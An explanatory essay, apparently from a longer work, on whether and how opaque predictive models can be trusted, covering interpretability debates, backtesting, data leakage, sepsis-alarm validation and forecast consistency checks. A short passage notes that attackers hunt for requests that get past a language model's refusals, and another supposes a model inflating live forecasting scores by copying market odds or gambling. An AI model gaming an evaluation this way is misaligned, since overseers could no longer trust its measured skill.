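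The language models simulating experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the language models usually predicted a smaller effect from AI than the humans did, and they were more certain, especially about more capable systems. Nobody knows whether they were more accurate, because no one has observed the outcomes. Replacing people with language models made it practical to fill in nine detailed models, but it narrowed the stated uncertainty without any new evidence about attacks.

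The benchmarks are another weakness. Murray and colleagues rejected most of the available ones, often because they used multiple-choice questions or AI judges, and kept two with exact scoring. Neither measures how well a model can deceive people, so for attacks that begin with a phishing email, the experts had to infer that skill from how well the model solves hacking puzzles.

The researchers found that current AI increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which they published partly so that experts can find the specific number they disagree with. The comparison between attacks with and without AI is more reliable than either total because an error that affects both equally, such as doubling the damage per attack, cancels out, though an error about what AI changes does not. In the invented attack, expected damage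 rises by 51% if AI raises the success rate at each step from 70% to 75%, and by 123% if AI raises it to 80%. Experts would find it hard to tell those two cases apart.

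## Can demonstrated accuracy justify a model nobody can explain?

Nobody can yet check those damage estimates against real AI-assisted attacks. But many other opaque models make predictions that people can check, and some have excellent records. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether a good record alone justifies relying on a model nobody can explain.

### The case for insisting on interpretable models

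The best-known argument against relying on such models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is concerned with decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For most high-stakes problems, someone could build an interpretable model about as accurate as the best black box.
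2. A post-hoc explanation cannot fully match the black box it describes, so it will sometimes mislead people.
3. People can find errors more easily in a model they can read, and can see which facts it leaves out.
4. An organisation that uses a black box for such decisions therefore usually accepts the dangers of opacity without gaining any accuracy.

Rudin's main example for the first premise is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, but on data from Broward County, Florida, a program found three rules that together were about as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Long questionnaires also make mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of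 the entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%.

COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that experts designed it without standard machine learning, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison between COMPAS and simple rules is a good reason not to pay for a secret score, but it doesn't show that simple rules can match a neural network trained on rich data.

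When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results, correcting the data and starting again, which is easier with an interpretable model. In a 2018 competition on credit default, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but interpretable models did just as well as black boxes.

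Images are a harder case for interpretable models because deep networks are much more accurate on them than simpler models are. Rudin's colleagues built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training photographs, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary networks they had started from. A user can see which parts it matched, but not how its deeper layers calculated the similarity.

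Rudin accepts that some high-stakes problems may need a black box but has not yet encountered one that does. She proposes forbidding black boxes for certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal of hers would require sellers to report how well interpretable methods performed on the same problem. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial Rudin co-wrote, criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable model. Unless they try, they can't know how much accuracy they would lose by using one.

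### Why an accurate simple model often exists

The proposed reason to expect Rudin's first premise to hold is the "Rashomon set", the set of models whose accuracy is within some small margin of the best. If this set is very large, at least one model in it is likely to be simple. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four characters describe the same crime differently.

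*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives an example with 100,000 possible models, of which 1% are nearly as accurate as the best. Suppose 526 of the 100,000 are simple, and simplicity is unrelated to accuracy. The chance that none of the simple models is in that 1% is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the models are nearly as accurate as the best, the chance that no simple model is among them rises to about 59%.

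The researchers call this random-draw assumption artificial. Every simple model could be too crude for a problem, just as three rules about individual pixels would be too crude to recognise a face. The researchers also prove a version of their result without this assumption, but it requires each complex model to have a simple one that behaves much like it, and it is unclear whether this is true for images.

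For most real problems, nobody can count all the models with near-best accuracy, known as the Rashomon set. But it is easy to compare several very different methods. If they achieve about the same accuracy, the set may well be large, and it is worth looking for an interpretable model in it.

Chance in the outcomes makes a simple competitor more likely. Whether a released prisoner is arrested may depend on whether he happens to find a job. Suppose a complex model would be wrong about 10% of people if chance played no part, and a simple one about 15%. Now let chance reverse some of the outcomes at random:

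| Outcomes reversed | Complex model's errors | Simple model's errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| 20% | 26% | 29% | 3 points |
| 40% | 42% | 43% | 1 point |

Some of the complex model's correct judgments about people now count as errors, and some of the simple model's mistakes now count as correct by chance. The gap in accuracy narrows even though neither model has changed.

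*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how noisy data leads analysts to simpler models. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more between samples, so results on the training data become a worse guide to new cases. An analyst who tests on held-out data will notice this and restrict the search to simpler models. A larger share of these simpler models are nearly as good as the best one among them, which makes it easier to find one that people can read. The researchers observed this larger share in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. When they added noise to real data, the best-performing trees also became shallower.

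The case for relying on accuracy alone is also weaker because equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. Two models that are each wrong about 26% of people could disagree about as many as 52% of people. If one rates a defendant high-risk and the other low-risk, their equal accuracy gives the court no reason to prefer either rating. An interpretable model at least lets the defendant see the rule and dispute it, although the choice between equally accurate models is still arbitrary.

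### Can an explanation be faithful?

Rudin supports her second premise by arguing that if an explanation matched the black box in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. So if they still need the black box, the explanation must differ from it in some cases. An explanation that matches the black box for 90% of people is wrong about the other 10%, and users don't know who those people are.

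Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction may misdescribe how the model works. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself was biased against black defendants. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula containing race can imitate a score that never uses it. Another common explanation method highlights the parts of an image that influenced a network. Rudin shows a picture of a husky in which this method highlights nearly the same areas for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

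The argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against attempts to describe a whole model. Narrower statements can be exactly true, though incomplete. If a lender says that the model would have approved the same applicant with $1,000 less debt, anyone with access can check this by changing that figure and running the model again. Rudin replies that such statements still don't show people how to weigh facts outside the database, such as unusual circumstances of a crime.

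*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. Experiments on users have had mixed results. Boris Babic and colleagues point out, in a paper covered by HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, that the opaque model still makes the decision, however clear the explanation is.

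### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) measures how much of a model an explanation conveys by rebuilding the model's predictions from the explanation. Many explanations amount to a curve for each feature, showing how its value raises or lowers the prediction. Suppose a black box predicts a 30% risk on average, and the curves show that one patient's age adds 12 percentage points and her blood pressure adds 5. The rebuilt prediction is 47%. If the black box actually predicted 55%, the curves miss 8 points, perhaps because high blood pressure is especially dangerous at her age.

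The researchers repeat this on cases that were not used to build either the model or the explanation. They add up the curves without adjusting their weights, because a second model trained on the curves could learn things that the explanation didn't contain. As a check, they shuffle the values along each curve, which makes the rebuilt predictions worse than always predicting the black box's average.

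They tested four kinds of black-box model on 13 datasets. Eight of the datasets have yes-or-no outcomes, which AUROC requires. The table includes three of the four explanation methods. SHAP divides each prediction among the features, partial dependence sets a feature to one value for every case and averages the predictions, and LIME fits a simple model around each case.

| Predictor | AUROC for real outcomes | Black box's variation reproduced |
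|---|---|---|
| Black boxes, on average | 0.917 | – |
| Interpretable additive model | 0.900 | – |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 80% |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 70% |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 54% |

The black boxes ranked 1.7 more pairs per hundred correctly than the interpretable model. Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin's view, because a user of a black box keeps this extra accuracy and can get explanations that convey nearly as much as the interpretable model would. They add that the results don't settle the debate, which also concerns whether people can audit a model and contest its decisions.

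The combination they favour reveals little about why the black box is more accurate. They attribute its remaining advantage to interactions between features, which separate curves cannot show. Someone who reads the SHAP curves therefore learns mostly what an additive model could also have shown. The curves could still expose a mistake like the asthma rule, which concerned a single feature.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. An interpretable model with a few readable interactions might recover some of the lost accuracy, but the study didn't test one. The gap could also be larger, because 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box and a developer would use the best. The eight datasets include heart disease and diabetes, but also spam, speech sounds and wine quality. The researchers left out datasets with mostly two-valued features, including one on credit, because such data can't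 be used to distinguish between the explanation methods. A bank or a court therefore can't infer from the average gap how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model.

Explanations also work less well when features are strongly correlated. Partial dependence may then evaluate the model on combinations that rarely occur, such as a very tall adult who weighs 40 kilograms. In artificial data with a correlation of 0.85 between features, the rebuilt predictor reproduced 89% of the variation in one tree-based model's predictions but only 54% of the variation in a neural network's.

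A high score doesn't mean that people can understand the explanation. An explanation that spreads its content over forty features could score well and still be useless in a clinic. Two other popular measures, which reward explanations for concentrating on a few features, have a worse fault. They ranked an intact explanation above a deliberately damaged one only about a third of the time.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

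The philosopher Alex John London starts from how medicine treats drugs. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues along these lines:

1. Doctors are right to prescribe treatments that work in good trials, even when nobody knows how they work.
2. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation is weaker evidence than a good trial.
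3. A black box with proven accuracy is in the same position as such a treatment.
4. Choosing a less accurate model because people can explain it may therefore harm patients without good reason.

The first premise has strong support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and researchers still aren't sure why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. The second premise also has support. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats are a warning of sudden death. In a trial published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients who took two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

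Interpretable models don't necessarily provide the explanations that doctors want, either. London cites an account in which justifying a computer's recommendation requires knowing the causes at work in the field. In an interpretable model, the weight for asthma shows how asthma affects the predicted risk, but not why asthmatic patients survived.

The third premise is the weakest. A drug trial compares patients who receive the drug with patients who don't, whereas an accuracy test usually compares predictions with old records. The pneumonia network did well on such a test despite the danger it posed to asthmatics. The equivalent of a drug trial would be to choose hospitals at random to use the model and compare their patients' death rate with the rate at other hospitals. London's argument supports models that have passed such a trial much better than it supports models that only have a high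 AUROC.

A drug is also chemically the same in every hospital, whereas a model may depend on local details. Rudin describes a neural network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's disease. The network's accuracy in one hospital would be poor evidence of its accuracy in another with different equipment. London himself wants regulators to limit such systems to the specific tasks for which they have been validated.

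Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. As an invented example, suppose doctors alone are right 80% of the time, a black box 92% and an interpretable model 90%. If doctors follow the black box in half of cases and the interpretable model in four-fifths, and otherwise use their own judgment, they will be right 86% of the time with the black box and 88% with the interpretable model. A hospital would have to measure its own rates.

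Blackman reviews the medical debate and finds a compelling case against letting black boxes act autonomously, but not for rejecting all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Trusting a reliable process

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a more general position called computational reliabilism. It builds on a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Just as people can trust their eyesight without understanding optics, researchers can trust a computer's results if the process that produced them is reliable, even if no one can follow its steps. Durán and Formanek look for evidence of reliability in checks of the program and its results, agreement between different models, a history of successful use, and expert knowledge.

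A difficulty for this view is deciding which process has to be reliable. The pneumonia network reliably ranked patients who had received ordinary hospital care, but it would have been unreliable at identifying asthmatic patients who could safely go home. Its overall record can't show which of these tasks matters for a particular decision.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, try to specify when a record of accuracy is enough to justify using an algorithm nobody can explain. Astronomers make images of black holes from sparse radio measurements, so an algorithm has to fill large gaps. Doboszewski and Elder require that its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and that researchers track any bias their choices introduce. They also say astronomers should test the algorithm on something they have already studied by other means.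 Where astronomers can compare results with independent methods, Doboszewski and Elder see little need for an explainable algorithm. But they would not trust a claimed discovery that rested mainly on machine learning without independent support.

In their example of failure, a cosmology network estimated the density of matter in simulated universes to within 10% from the properties of a single galaxy, but it could not do so for galaxies from a different simulation program.

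In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan asks instead whether scientists can understand the world through a model they don't understand. She argues that the main obstacle is often "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting what the model has learned to the thing it is supposed to represent. Doctors already have good evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to skin cancer, so an opaque network that classifies moles can add to what they know. A network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs had no comparable support. Its developers suggested that hormones before birth shape the face, but the network might have been using grooming or camera angle.

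Making a model readable doesn't remove this kind of uncertainty. Bankers could read every symbol of the Gaussian copula, but they had little evidence that its fixed correlation described a housing crash. Doboszewski and Elder reach a similar conclusion about images of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, where the greater problem is that astronomers don't fully understand the physical simulations that would supply the training data. However, Sullivan's argument is about understanding, and a hospital may be justified in using a model even if its doctors learn nothing from it.

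### Are human experts held to a lower standard?

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. A judge can give reasons for refusing bail, but nobody can inspect the process in the judge's brain that led to the decision.

The reasons people give can be unreliable, too. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many who missed a swap explained their supposed choice, sometimes by mentioning features found only in the face they had rejected.

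Experts do not earn their authority through superior accuracy. London points out in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that health professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to diagnose and predict, and underestimate statistical methods. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones across 136 studies of medicine and psychology. The statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, and clinicians were clearly better in only eight studies. But most of the statistical methods were simple formulas, so although the evidence favours calculation over intuition, it does not show that opaque models are more accurate than readable ones.

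There are good reasons to treat people and machines differently. A patient can question a doctor, ask for a second opinion and hold the doctor responsible. Doctors also have different blind spots, so one doctor's mistake affects only that doctor's patients, while a model used in a thousand hospitals can make the same mistake in all of them. These reasons don't exempt human judgement from testing, however, and a consistent standard could mean raising the requirements for people instead of lowering them for machines.

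### Frequent feedback and rare catastrophe

The case for relying on proven accuracy is strongest when the task is stable and feedback is frequent. ECMWF can keep comparing its weather network with new observations and physical forecasts, and its staff found and corrected the rain pox. Insisting on an interpretable model here would measurably reduce accuracy, since the simple correction to the physical forecast achieved only part of WeatherNext 2's gain. Rudin's argument still applies if someone finds an interpretable method that matches the network's accuracy.

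Feedback can be frequent but incomplete. A court soon learns whether the defendants it released were arrested again, but it never learns what the detained defendants would have done if released. A model can therefore build up a long record on released defendants while its errors about detained defendants stay hidden.

For a rare catastrophe such as a reactor core melt, there may be no outcomes to test a model against. Then no one can run London's trial, and Durán and Formanek can't appeal to a history of successful predictions, though engineers can still test parts of the system. Years without an accident are weak evidence, because many models with very different estimates of the risk would fit that record equally well. Choosing one that people can understand therefore gives up no demonstrated accuracy.

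A readable model of a catastrophe may still be badly wrong, so Sullivan's question about evidence matters most. The Reactor Safety Study lacked good evidence about joint failures, but its reviewers could at least criticise the control-rod calculation because the engineers had written it down. Human judgement does not make up for missing evidence, as NASA's managers showed with their estimate of the shuttle's risk. Experts who want their estimates of such a risk to count need to set out their reasoning as a modeller would.

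## How can an opaque model be validated?

People can test a model even if they can't follow its workings. Once outcomes are known, they can compare the model's forecasts with what happened, ideally in places and periods that its builders never used. Before then, they can check whether the forecasts are consistent with one another and how they respond when the inputs change. All of these tests can miss serious faults, and some need far more data than anyone has.

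### Counting a bank's bad days

A backtest compares a model's forecasts for past periods with what happened. Banks that use Value at Risk (VaR) models to set their own capital requirements must backtest them. Under the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank counts its "exceptions", the days on which it lost more than its one-day 99% VaR. In a year of about 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. Supervisors accept up to four (the green zone). Five to nine (yellow) usually lead to a higher capital requirement unless the bank can show that its model is sound. At ten or more (red), supervisors presume that the model is faulty.

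If the days are independent and the true exception rate is p, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the chances for each zone gives:

| True exception rate | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
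| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with a 2% exception rate, twice what it should be, still passes 44% of the time, while an accurate model lands in the yellow or red zone 11% of the time. The Basle Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off would keep both kinds of error low. Passing the inaccurate model may not matter much if losses follow a normal distribution, because its VaR would be only about 12% too low. The shortfall could be larger if extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies.

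A longer record would help. Over 1,000 days, the same rule would put the start of the yellow zone at 15 exceptions, and the 2% model would pass only about 10% of the time. But that is four years of trading, and the bank's portfolio, the markets and probably the model would have changed by then.

The test also covers less than it appears to. Capital requirements depended on losses over ten days, but traders change their positions so much in that time that the Committee thought comparing the model with actual ten-day results would mean little. Banks therefore test the one-day figure. Fees can also raise a day's trading result and hide a faulty model, so the Committee urged banks to also calculate what they would have gained or lost if their positions had stayed the same overnight. The days aren't really independent either, because one sudden change in the markets can cause ten exceptions within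 weeks, which is weaker evidence against a model than ten unrelated ones. The Basel Committee's current *Internal models approach* still requires backtesting but adds a second test of how well the model accounts for a trading desk's profits and losses.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Backtests are least informative about rare disasters. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3 ÷ n. The resulting "rule of three" is that after n trials without the event, its rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, with 95% confidence.

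NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one before *Challenger* broke apart. At 95% confidence, that record allows a loss rate of up to 12% per flight, so it was consistent with both the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. NASA had a 79% chance of completing all 24 flights safely if the engineers were right, and was almost certain to if the managers were. Supporting the managers' figure at the same confidence level would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

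Validating the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years would similarly require 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 600 years of running 100 reactors. Engineers would have redesigned the reactors many times by then, so the early years would no longer be good evidence about the later ones.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer tests whether a language model will help with something dangerous. A model that refuses all of 1,000 test requests might still comply with 3 in 1,000, which would mean 300 failures a day if people make 100,000 such requests daily. Even this estimate assumes that the test requests were independent and resembled the real ones. A thousand rewordings of one request might provide little more evidence than a single trial, and attackers look for requests that work rather than picking them at random.

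### Civil wars and missing data

A model can also pass a backtest because of leakage, which means that information about the answers has got into the data. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) found leakage in all 17 fields whose own researchers had looked for errors in machine-learning studies, affecting 329 papers. One study predicted high blood pressure from whether patients took drugs for it. In another, images of the same patients appeared in both the training and the test data, although the researchers claimed that the model would work on new patients.

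Kapoor and Narayanan then examined the prediction of civil wars, where complex models seemed far better than logistic regression. They found 12 recent papers that tested their models on separate data and published their code. Four of these claimed that complex models were superior. They found leakage in all four, and in none of the other eight. After they corrected it, complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers, and in the fourth the complex models' lead in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

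In the best-documented case, a 2016 paper by David Muchlinski and colleagues reported that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, vastly outperformed regression. Over 95% of the values in their test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values. The researchers filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from the other columns, one of which recorded whether a civil war had started.

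Suppose that in the training data, countries where wars began tended to export more farm produce. For a test country with no export figure, the program would put in a high number if a war had begun there and a low one if one hadn't. The forecasting model could then "predict" the war from the export figure. The program used a random forest to fill the gaps, in a way that gave random forests an advantage over regression. When Kapoor and Narayanan filled the gaps using only the training data, the advantage disappeared.

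Nobody could have found any of the four errors by reading the papers. Two published critiques of Muchlinski's study led the researchers to revise their code but missed the error in it. An out-of-sample test is reliable only if the data were separated properly, and outsiders need the code and the data to check this. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers explain in writing why the test data could not have influenced training, why each variable would be available at the time of a real forecast, and why the test cases resemble the ones the claim is about. These explanations could still be wrong, but reviewers would have specific claims to challenge.

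Even without leakage, a test can be too small to measure a model's performance precisely. One of the 12 papers tested its model on data with just 11 outbreaks of civil war. It reported an AUROC of 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, a range that includes both mediocre and excellent performance. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models.

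### Asking a language model about the past

Leakage is even harder to prevent when the forecaster is a language model, because its training data may include news reports of the events. Researchers usually ask only about events after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data supposedly end, and restrict any web search to pages from before the event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why neither precaution is reliable.

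A date filter relies on the dates that web pages report, which can be wrong. A search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page, supposedly from January, that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Even when the dates are correct, the results can hint at later events because today's search engine selects them. A search for "Wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with COVID-19.

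Training cutoffs are approximate too. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it was unaware of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that this doesn't prove the training data ran past October, since newspapers in October had already discussed a possible visit and the model could have guessed.

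The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a forecaster knows that a backtest includes only questions settled by January 2024, and one question is whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. The answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found this problem in at least 3.8% of the questions that Halawi and colleagues used to measure the value of news search, and in at least 10% of another set. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

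Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event can hint at their own answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Even weak classifiers exploited such patterns to answer over 80% of that set's yes-or-no questions correctly.

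### How much does leakage inflate a score?

A common check compares a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff and treats a drop as a sign of leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. The models could not have memorised the answers, but four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 Brier points relative to human forecasters. The largest difference is three times the gap between superforecasters and the best language model on ForecastBench in October 2025.

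The models did better on earlier questions because their knowledge was fresher. A forecaster who stopped reading the news in June will predict July's events better than December's without having seen any of the answers. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate this legitimate advantage from leakage, no matter how many questions researchers add.

Even partial leakage can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without leakage, but a partly memorized report that the event happened moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%. Its Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09, a three-quarters reduction in error. In general, if leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the true outcome, it multiplies the Brier score by (1 − w)². The score improves most on surprising outcomes, where an accurate forecast is also most impressive.

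Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to measure leakage with outside information. The first looks for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff, since a model's knowledge should go out of date gradually, while memorised answers end at the cutoff. The second uses a comparison model whose training ended before any of the events. Suppose the tested model's Brier score rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.19 after it, while the comparison model's rises from 0.20 to 0.23. Ageing knowledge explains 0.03 of the tested model's 0.04 rise and leakage explains the other 0.01, so its corrected score for the earlier period is 0.16. The second method works only if both models lose accuracy over time in the same way. If the comparison model is too weak to benefit from recent news, the estimate of leakage will be too high.

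Both methods detected leakage in models the researchers had deliberately contaminated and found none in a clean copy. Among leading models, they found one apparent case of leakage at the cutoff. In five other cases that would have looked suspicious under the common check, they found no significant effect, though they could have missed a small one.

Live questions avoid most of these problems. If a model forecasts an election that hasn't happened yet, neither its training data nor a search engine can contain the result. But the wait for the result can be months or years, and developers may have replaced the model by then.

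Live tests can still make a model look more skilled than it is. A model that can search the web may copy the odds from a prediction market and appear to match human forecasters. A model may also gamble. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that is a toss-up. A forecaster who says 50% to each gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. One who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty is equally likely to score 0 or 1. This is worse on average, but it beats the first forecaster half the time. Counting the 100 questions as independent tests would make that luck look like overwhelming evidence of skill.

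### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

External validation tests a model on data from people or places its developer didn't use. Hospitals have had particular reason to do this with a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Epic Systems, an American company whose patient-record software many hospitals use, released the program in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was proprietary, although it had a simple structure, a form of logistic regression.

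Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on patients there and got 0.63, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. It identified 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range at other hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results covering more than 900,000 cases and found an average of 0.65.

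One likely reason for the difference is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could look accurate because its predictions reflected that suspicion. Epic had also tested the model against a different definition of sepsis.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, built on the same type of decision-tree method as most of the leading M5 entries. It changed the features that critics had objected to and let each hospital tune the model on its own records. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They set the alarm at each one to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the test:

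| Health system | AUROC | Alarm threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the results matched the developer's figures. The old version was still running silently, and its AUROC on the same patients was between 0.65 and 0.84. The new, more complex version was more accurate at every site, though some of the gain may have come from the better choice of predictors and the local tuning.

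The table also shows why one hospital can't rely on another's result. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, its alarm would catch fewer than 60% of cases. The last column covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before they had a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. If we count those cases as missed, Michigan's alarm would catch about 42% of all sepsis cases instead of 60%.

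Measured performance also depends on what counts as one prediction. The figures in the table are for whole hospital visits, but the model produces a score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis in the next four hours, the AUROC at Michigan fell to 0.75. For predicting sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff at the four systems would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts for every real case.

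External validation needs enough cases of the outcome the model predicts, regardless of the total number of patients. Michigan's 1,345 sepsis cases gave a 95% interval from 0.81 to 0.83, far narrower than the interval from 11 civil wars. But a large sample doesn't fix a flawed outcome measure. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, so they would have missed patients whose sepsis no doctor noticed. An alarm could also prompt those orders and so appear correct, although recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the hospitals introduced the new version. The study wasn't designed to test whether the alarm saved lives.

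### Do the forecasts contradict each other?

Evaluators can test whether a model's forecasts are logically consistent before any outcome is known. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one forecast is wrong. A bettor could sell the forecaster a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

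Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score. They used ten rules of probability. One is that the chance of an event and the chance of its opposite must add up to 1. Another is that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, must equal the chance of both. A program generates related questions, puts them to the model separately and calculates how much a bettor could be sure of winning. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, the score is

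−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite score 0.01, which the researchers treat as the smallest failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% score 0.057. Both pairs miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the second is a more serious mistake because the 1% forecast means the opposite is nearly impossible, while the 89% forecast implies it has an 11% chance.

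Models that were more consistent also tended to forecast better. For some rules, including the one about conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was above 0.9, but inconsistency on other rules was a poor predictor of accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to be more consistent, accuracy did not improve. Consistency seems to result from good forecasting, and a developer who trains a model to pass the checks could destroy their value as a test. The checks also can't detect a forecaster whose views are coherent but mistaken.

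### Changing the inputs

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers vary a model's inputs and record how much the output changes. They only need to run the model, not see inside it. The analysis of CovidSim worked this way, and Keepin's calculations showed how much the IIASA energy scenarios depended on small differences in cost.

Varying one input at a time takes few runs but can miss interactions. Suppose a model predicts that hospitals will overflow only if a new virus strain arrives and schools stay open. If the starting forecast assumes no new strain and closed schools, changing either assumption alone still produces no overflow, so neither appears to matter. Testing ten inputs separately at a low and a high value takes 21 runs, including the starting point, while testing every combination of low and high values takes 1,024. Neither method can reveal the effect of something the model leaves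 out.

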